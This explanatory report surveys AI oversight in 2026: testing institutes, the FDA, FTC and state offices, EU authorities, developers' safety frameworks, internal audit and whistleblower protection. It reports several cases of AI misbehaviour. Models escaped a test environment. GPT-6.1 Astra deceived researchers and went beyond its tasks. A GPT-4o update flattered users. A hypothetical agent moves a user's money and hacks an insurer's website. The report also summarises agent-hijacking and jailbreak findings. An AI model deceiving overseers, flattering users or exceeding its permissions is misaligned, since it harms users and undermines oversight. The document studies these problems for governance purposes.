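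CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

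The center tests models under these agreements and gives the developers feedback. It also evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI risks. As of July 2026, none of these duties was written into law.

The center's best-documented success came in July 2025, when its researchers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

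The center can test a model without the developer's agreement if anyone can download its weights. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. These findings could help a company choose a supplier, but they gave the American government no power over DeepSeek.

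The public record of CAISI's findings is thinner for 2026. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies chose not to mention, but outsiders can no longer check because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. Its tests also seem to have had little effect on that month's export controls on Anthropic's models.

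The comparison with Britain suggests that a testing institute needs allies inside government. UK AISI has no more legal authority than its American counterpart, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their systems, and regulators use the institute's findings in their work. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

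### Japan, South Korea and the international network

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Much of its early work was guidance, including a manual on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate misuse and advise companies, but sets no fines.

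South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within a state electronics research centre. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute, which gives the Korean body a basis in law that the British one lacks. The science ministry holds the enforcement powers. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks, and the ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

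These two institutes belong to an international network with those of Britain, the United States, the EU and several other countries. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model. In one exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, they tested in ten languages and found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English.

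The network can't require anything of its members or of developers. It took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, and Beaumont says the change reflects a commitment to rigorous, evidence-based methods. Christoph thinks regulators elsewhere could build on what the EU learns if institutes share standards for tests and documentation. Sharing the models themselves is harder, because an institute that tests an unreleased model usually has to keep what it learns confidential, and the American government may limit which foreign bodies get early access.

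### How far voluntary access goes

Voluntary testing works well when the developer and the government want the same thing. OpenAI had a strong reason to repair a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' accounts, and free expert testing is valuable to any company. An institute that can't punish a developer may also see more, because engineers can show it a half-finished safeguard without worrying that it will be used as evidence against them. The institute can also test a model before release, when the AI Office's authority is most in doubt.

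The interests of UK AISI and an AI company diverge when a repair is expensive. If the institute found a serious danger a week before an important launch, it could warn the company, the government and eventually the public, but the company could still go ahead. Publishing the finding would put pressure on the company, but the institute would depend on that same company for early access to its next model.

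Access is also weakest after something has gone wrong. Neither institute could have demanded OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face attack, or the training records of the model responsible. METR and Redwood investigated because OpenAI invited them, and they accepted limits on what they would examine. The institutes also can't compel access from a developer that never signs an agreement, and a company with a lot to hide has little reason to sign. Some companies won't accept even a voluntary code. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer to refuse the EU's Code of Practice, although Meta must still obey the EU's AI Act.

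In its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office began by accepting what the companies chose to provide, as the British and American institutes do. When those documents proved inadequate, it could send a formal demand, with a fine of up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer. UK AISI and CAISI could only have asked again, because they have no legal power to compel an answer.

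## What do sector regulators and US states already cover?

Many of the bodies that oversee AI are much older than the testing institutes and have legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. In the United States, medical regulators review diagnostic software, road-safety officials collect crash reports from automated cars, and consumer protection officials pursue companies that mislead customers. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026) describes federal oversight as a patchwork of sector rules, agency guidance, purchasing policies and voluntary standards, with no single underlying law. California and New York have added offices for frontier models, and the EU relies on national authorities to enforce much of its AI Act.

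### AI medical devices

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the number authorised at about 1,450 in June, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counted 1,614 entries on the agency's list as of 5 September, though the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

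Of those 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Only 21 went through premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and requires clinical evidence. Most authorisations therefore show that a device is comparable to an older one, which is a lower standard than showing in a trial that patients do better.

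The FDA reviews a device as it is at one point in time, which suits a hip implant better than software that its manufacturer keeps retraining. Significant changes normally need a new submission, but since 2022 the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will check each one.

For example, a manufacturer of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, test it on scans that weren't used to train it, and release the update only if it misses no more strokes than before. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release that update without another submission. Training the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

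Few manufacturers use these plans. IntuitionLabs relays an estimate that 10.2% of new AI clearances included one by 2025. A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues calls the low uptake a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. A plan would be harder to write for a device built on another company's frontier model, because the manufacturer may not know what the developer will change next.

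The FDA's authority also depends on what the software is for. Congress has excluded administrative software, wellness apps and electronic patient records. It has also excluded some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A model that summarises patient records, like the one in the earlier hospital example, might therefore fall outside the FDA's authority, even though a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone.

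As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In March it gave a patient-facing app from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sale.

Problems that arise after a device goes on sale are harder to catch. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate may never cause an event that anyone traces back to it. Congress has told the FDA to report on what new powers it would need to monitor AI devices in use. Some people in the debate think existing law is flexible enough. The agency has recently loosened its guidance on wellness products and tools for clinicians.

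### What the Federal Trade Commission can investigate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices by most companies, though not by banks. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertised an agent as securely contained when it knew otherwise, the FTC could bring a deception case. If weak safeguards let an agent empty customers' bank accounts, the FTC might have an unfairness case even if the developer had promised nothing.

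The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information from companies without suspecting an offence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the recipients, according to IT-Online.

The FTC's 2026 investigation could end in court. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the agency opened the investigation over the summer and also planned to seek information from METR. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).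 Investigators can use the internal records and marketing materials to compare what a company knew with what it told customers.

On 26 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

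The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It usually obtains an order, and the company faces fines for breaking it. The orders can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed using customers' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

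These powers are a poor fit for the summer's break-ins. The FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, which is difficult when a developer's agents attack another company during an internal test. Showing that the developer had misled its own customers about safety might be easier. The agency also can't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

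### California's emergency office

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Large developers must also send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

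The office can't fine anyone itself, so the state attorney general has to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that SB 53 also doesn't give the office broad power to make rules. When officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, they couldn't lower the threshold on their own for future attacks.

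California wants outside auditors to do the technical checks on AI. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to speed up the state's new system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### New York's DIGIT

In January 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that the office would enforce a range of state AI rules. The amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March, created an office in the same department but didn't name it, as the law firm Davis Polk noted.

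New York's AI oversight office, DIGIT, will receive the RAISE Act's incident reports and recommend changes to the law, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and they must register by 1 January 2027.

DIGIT is running, but it was still very small in the autumn. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. Large developers will each pay a share of the office's operating costs, much as banks and insurers already pay DFS for their supervision.

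DIGIT has more legal power than its Californian counterpart. It can write detailed rules to carry out the act and charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. It could use its rules to explain when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", one of the phrases that left the Hugging Face case uncertain. It couldn't remove the requirement for death or injury from the other categories, because the legislature wrote that into the act.

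The attorney general, Letitia James, handles the largest penalties and can take large developers to court. On 17 November she announced a unit to bring these cases and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also enforce other state laws, including one requiring chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

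A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Both ideas depend on federal law not preempting, or overriding, state laws.

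Most other states have far less capacity. In a November survey cited by StateScoop, an association of government chief information officers found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives. But 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

### National authorities in the EU

The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on particular products and uses, such as hiring software or AI in medical scanners. They can demand documents from companies, order them to correct or withdraw products, and fine them. The maximum fine for a banned practice, such as social scoring, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the maximum is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

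Ireland decided to use its existing regulators to oversee AI. By September 2025 it had designated 15 authorities, including the Central Bank of Ireland for financial services and the Health Products Regulatory Authority for medical devices. In February 2026 the government published the outline of a law to create an AI Office of Ireland, with a target opening date of 1 August. The office would coordinate the other authorities, act as the country's contact point for the EU, and give smaller regulators access to technical experts. Sector regulators would still handle complaints in their own fields, such as a complaint about an AI lending tool.

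For now, these authorities have few of the Act's rules to enforce. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the main duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human supervision, do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in 2026 because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028 instead of August 2027. In the meantime, the authorities can use older laws on medical devices, banking and data protection.

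### One agent across health, finance and software

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose agent to the public, and a woman with diabetes gives it access to her medical records, bank account and laptop. The agent misreads a test result and tells her to take less insulin. It then moves money out of her savings to buy a glucose monitor and applies for a loan to cover the rest. When her insurer's website rejects a claim, the agent writes a program that exploits a flaw in the site to change the decision.

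| What the agent does | Who could act | Where that power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong insulin advice | The FDA, or the medical-device authority in an EU country | The developer must intend the agent for a medical purpose |
| Moves savings and applies for a loan | DFS and other financial regulators | They mainly supervise financial firms, and the developer may not be one |
| Breaks into the insurer's website | Police and prosecutors | Hacking laws generally require a person who intended the break-in |
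| Any of these, if the developer misled customers or left them exposed to serious harm | The FTC and state attorneys general | They usually act after the harm |

The FDA's authority over an AI agent could depend on how the developer describes it. An agent advertised as a diabetes adviser would probably count as a medical device. The same model might not count as one if it were advertised as a general assistant, with a warning not to rely on it for medical advice, even if thousands of people used it to set their insulin doses.

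Financial regulators are still learning what AI agents do. In the first week of December 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) asked financial firms and AI developers how they use consumer-facing agents, what data the agents use, and how firms control the agents' actions, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). DFS says it will use the answers to inform future policy. If a bank supplied the agent, DFS could already examine the bank's controls, because existing bank rules cover the models that banks use.

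DFS also houses DIGIT, so one department could in principle examine both the bank and the developer. But the woman's case would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the RAISE Act. The bad insulin advice might injure her but is not obviously a loss of control, and the break-in, which looks much more like one, injures nobody.

The EU comes closer to having one responsible body. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Act lets the AI Office supervise both. The office could therefore investigate the whole agent, though it would still need medical and financial regulators to judge the advice and the loan.

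In the United States, no regulator is responsible for checking how a mistake in one field causes harm in another. The FDA could test the insulin advice and a bank supervisor could check the limit on transfers. Both might be satisfied, but neither would learn that a misread test result can lead the agent to borrow money and then break into a website. CAISI might test the agent's hacking ability before release if the developer agreed, but nobody has to approve the agent as a whole.

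The same problem could affect many people at once. If an update led the agent to move 50,000 customers' savings on the same morning, each bank would see some unusual but apparently authorised transfers. The developer might be the only organisation able to see the pattern, but neither state's law would require it to report the event unless the event met the definition of a critical safety incident.

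Bommasani and colleagues note that California ordered its agencies in 2023 to review their existing powers over AI and recommend updates. Such reviews can find gaps within each agency's field but are less likely to find gaps between fields unless the agencies work through cases like this one together.

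## What do AI developers' own safety teams do, and who can overrule them?

A developer's safety staff can test a model during training, read the records of what it does inside the company, and warn the chief executive the same day they find a problem. Senior executives usually make the final decision on a release.

### The work, from training to release

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that could significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that could create a danger with no precedent. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts.

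Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind staff add a safety margin by setting alert thresholds that warn them when a model might become dangerous before its next full assessment. Google also does less structured testing. One of its red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026).

An OpenAI model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. Staff list the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm and choose a safeguard for each, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching accounts for misuse, or limiting some abilities to vetted customers. They also decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result is good enough. A Safeguards Report describes the safeguards and the risk that remains.

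Developers also monitor the agents that work for their own employees, to catch any that exceed their permissions, deceive their users or interfere with the company's systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the goal of having "eyes on everything" in the company's internal AI development. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by AI systems or employees. People then have to investigate what the AI finds.

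This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to all of a company's work and its supply of chips stayed the same, it could do about a sixth less:

1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17

Someone must also be responsible for acting on warnings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, describes how it responds to them. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer or the press. Staff judge how serious it is and notify the right teams, who contain the problem and look for its cause. The company then checks whether it has to tell a regulator. The document doesn't name the person who must stop a misbehaving agent or set a deadline for doing so. This omission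 is significant because OpenAI noticed models escaping a test environment in May 2026 and let the test continue.

The last step is to justify the release in writing. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. Google requires a safety case for models that reach its most serious danger levels. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

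OpenAI's Astra model went through much of this process in a few weeks. On 7 August 2026, after several days of testing, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. By 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The company released GPT-6 Astra later that month.

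The framework was less ready than the testers. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it didn't announce a rewrite until 18 August, 11 days after it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level.

### Three lines of defence

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line is the teams that create a risk and have to manage it, such as the researchers training a new model. The second is specialists who help and challenge those teams, such as a safety team that sets the tests. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

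Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied this scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He then argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). At the time, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit team.

Schuett argues mainly that boards may be poorly informed, because outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and a head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

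At an AI developer, an auditor could ask why staff never tested for a particular ability, or whether the people who built a model also interpreted its test results. The auditor could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett thinks these checks are necessary because a pause costs a developer so much that everyone involved has a reason to decide the safeguards are good enough.

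Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The directors reportedly believed Altman had withheld important information from them. He admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome.

Schuett also acknowledges several drawbacks. Audits slow decisions down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor might have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

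The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Having all three lines also doesn't guarantee good risk management. Silicon Valley Bank had an internal audit department, but the year before the bank collapsed, supervisors criticised that department, the board and the bank's risk management.

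Since Schuett wrote, the EU's Code of Practice has given developers a reason to act by calling on them to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their risk management works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers the practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, how often they should report, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Using employees makes it easier to protect secrets, but outsiders are more independent.

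OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code, but none of their published frameworks describes an internal audit team that reports to the board on AI safety. Anthropic comes closest, since it regularly reviews its own compliance and pays an outside party to review it about once a year. The outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

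### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares OpenAI's decision rules of April 2025, which the company still referred to in May 2026, with Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google's framework of April 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff write reports, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews them | In-house experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it | Staff assess the model and write a safety case if it reaches a critical level |
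| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function"; a Launch Review forum approves model releases |
| Who can block or reverse the decision | The board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing | The framework does not say |
| What the board sees | Its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports | The report, the decision and internal criticism, normally after approval | The framework does not say; some directors sit on a council that discusses long-term AI risks |

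OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards, but it cannot veto anything. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and decide whether to reappoint them. They can also make a decision without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but this power is only useful if the directors learn about a disagreement in time. The decision rules don't give the advisory group a way to appeal to the board. A simple improvement would be to notify the board automatically whenever the chief executive rejects the group's advice.

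At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, puts the safety policy into practice and approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report only after two executives have approved it. The trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can request an outside review at any time.

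Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report in advance if its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats this as additional oversight for special cases. It also points out that Anthropic can tell the public in these reports that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the points where someone can refuse approval, but notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, though, and the company must publish the change by the day it takes effect.

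Anthropic also relies on its own employees as a check. It shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them, so an executive who wanted to keep a serious problem out of the public version could expect many colleagues to notice.

Google discloses the least about who decides. Its framework covers governance in a single paragraph, which refers to clear responsibilities and "escalation procedures" but names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The progress report does name the Launch Review forum, but doesn't list its members. Google may well have strict unpublished rules, but outsiders can't hold it to them.

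### When a rival releases something worse

All three developers can relax their own standards if a competitor is less careful, though each sets different conditions. The argument is that if other companies already offer an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, another such model may add little risk.

OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announces the change, keeps them stronger than the rival's and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if rivals play a "major role" in its case for going ahead. Google's staff may consider rivals' models among other factors, and the company sets no special procedure for this. Anthropic's approach is the strongest on paper, because people other than the chief executive have to agree. But its executives write the case for going ahead, so they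 have a lot of influence over whether rivals appear to play a major role in it.

The companies also have different rules for internal models, which matters after the Hugging Face break-in. Google requires approval before "high-risk" internal use of a model that reaches certain levels of research ability or stealth. OpenAI's framework covers an agent used only by employees if it represents a substantial advance. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and its staff may already be using the model during that time.

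### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety in the company's own tests, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned a major launch in October and expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

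*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the test results. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are especially serious in a model that people would leave to work alone. They also differ from the dangers that OpenAI's thresholds measure. A model can be no better at hacking than its predecessor and still be less safe if it is more likely to do things nobody asked for.

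In August, before the decision, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

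This is good evidence that a developer's tests can change a commercial decision, but the decision was easier than it might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Regulators were also watching the company closely after the break-ins. A harder case would be one in which the company badly needed the model and its safety staff and chief executive interpreted the test results differently.

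### Teams dissolved, hurried or overruled

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

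The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 OpenAI's staff had about a week to run safety tests on GPT-4o before a launch date that executives had already chosen. The company said it hadn't cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4 had received six months of work the year before. A fixed date gives staff little chance to investigate anything unexpected, though shorter tests aren't always worse, since staff can reuse tools and a model may differ little from the last.

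OpenAI overruled some of its expert testers in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o that they thought felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The updated model flattered people and encouraged bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that it had made the wrong call and said it would give more weight to such warnings in future.

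The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

The three lines of defence help explain why such a reorganisation matters even if nobody loses their job. Safety specialists who move into product teams may spot problems earlier and get them fixed more easily, which strengthens the first line. But they then report to the managers whose work they are supposed to challenge, so the company loses part of its second line.

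These cases all come from OpenAI, which has had more press attention and more public departures than its rivals. They don't prove that its rivals treat safety staff better.

### What insiders know, and whom they depend on

No outside examiner can fully replace these teams. Safety staff understand the company's tools because they helped to build them, and they also work fast. OpenAI issued a public warning within days of its first worrying results on Astra, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

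Safety staff depend on their employer for their salaries, their computing power and often shares that gain value when a product sells. This can put pressure on most of them even without an order from management. A researcher who has helped to build a model for a year may sincerely interpret an unclear result as good news. Schuett worries about this kind of bias and recommends that auditors sit in when staff discuss test results.

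Pressure can also affect what a company publishes after its staff have done honest work. For example, METR's review showed that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report included doubts that the public version left out.

Examiners inside the company are better at finding a problem, but outside examiners are better placed to say that the company hasn't fixed it, provided they have seen enough of the evidence and the company can't stop them from publishing.

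### Protecting employees who speak up

When executives reject a warning, an employee can complain inside the company, go to a regulator or speak publicly. OpenAI's staff can report suspected breaches of its framework through a "Raising Concerns" policy, and the company promises to investigate. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, which helps them learn of decisions they may want to object to.

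Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, staff can choose who receives a report on a breach, but the recipients must include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, they must include a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate.

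Schuett proposes that internal audit receive these complaints. An auditor who reports to the board has less reason to protect an executive. Because the information stays inside the company, an employee can also describe a dangerous ability without publicising it. Schuett acknowledges that auditors don't usually do this job. The arrangement would also fail if senior managers had already gained influence over the audit team.

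Contracts can stop staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it. Anthropic now promises that its agreements won't prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Taking concerns past a manager to the board can also feel risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo criticising its security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this without the personnel records, so other employees have to guess how safe it is to contact the board.

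Whistleblowers' legal protection depends on where they work and what they report. California's law gives its strongest protection only to staff whose job involves the most serious safety risks. The EU's whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People it covers can go to the authorities without complaining to the company first. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason.

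The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but it isn't clear how much it would help an engineer employed in San Francisco. It also might not cover a tester who believes a model is dangerous but can't point to a rule the company has broken. If the chief executive has lawfully overruled that tester, a company policy may be the tester's only protection.

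## How does an organisation that only uses AI set up such a department?

A hospital or bank that buys an AI model can't retrain it and usually can't inspect it. But the organisation can decide where to use the model, what data and equipment it can reach, who checks its work and when to stop using it. The oversight unit makes these decisions or checks that someone else has made them.

### From inventory to off switch

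The unit starts by listing every AI system in use. This is hard because AI often arrives as a new feature in software the organisation already owns, or through a chatbot account that an employee opened without asking. Agents need their own entries. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of large organisations scaling up agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

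Next, the unit grades each system by how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could undo the harm, and how much the system does on its own. A factory might put a model that drafts maintenance reports in the lowest grade and one that adjusts a furnace in the highest.

Someone other than the manager who wants the system should approve it, after testing it on the organisation's own data, because the vendor's results may not hold there. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At their hospital the tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

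Approval should come with limits on access. An agent that answers questions about invoices needs to read them but not pay them. It should also have its own login, so that administrators can tell its actions from employees' in the logs and cancel its access without locking anyone else out.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. For serious decisions, a person can approve each action before it happens, which specialists call having a human in the loop. A person can also watch the system and step in when necessary, which is called having a human on the loop. Both arrangements can fail if the person is overworked. A nurse who has to approve 400 AI summaries in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without a break.

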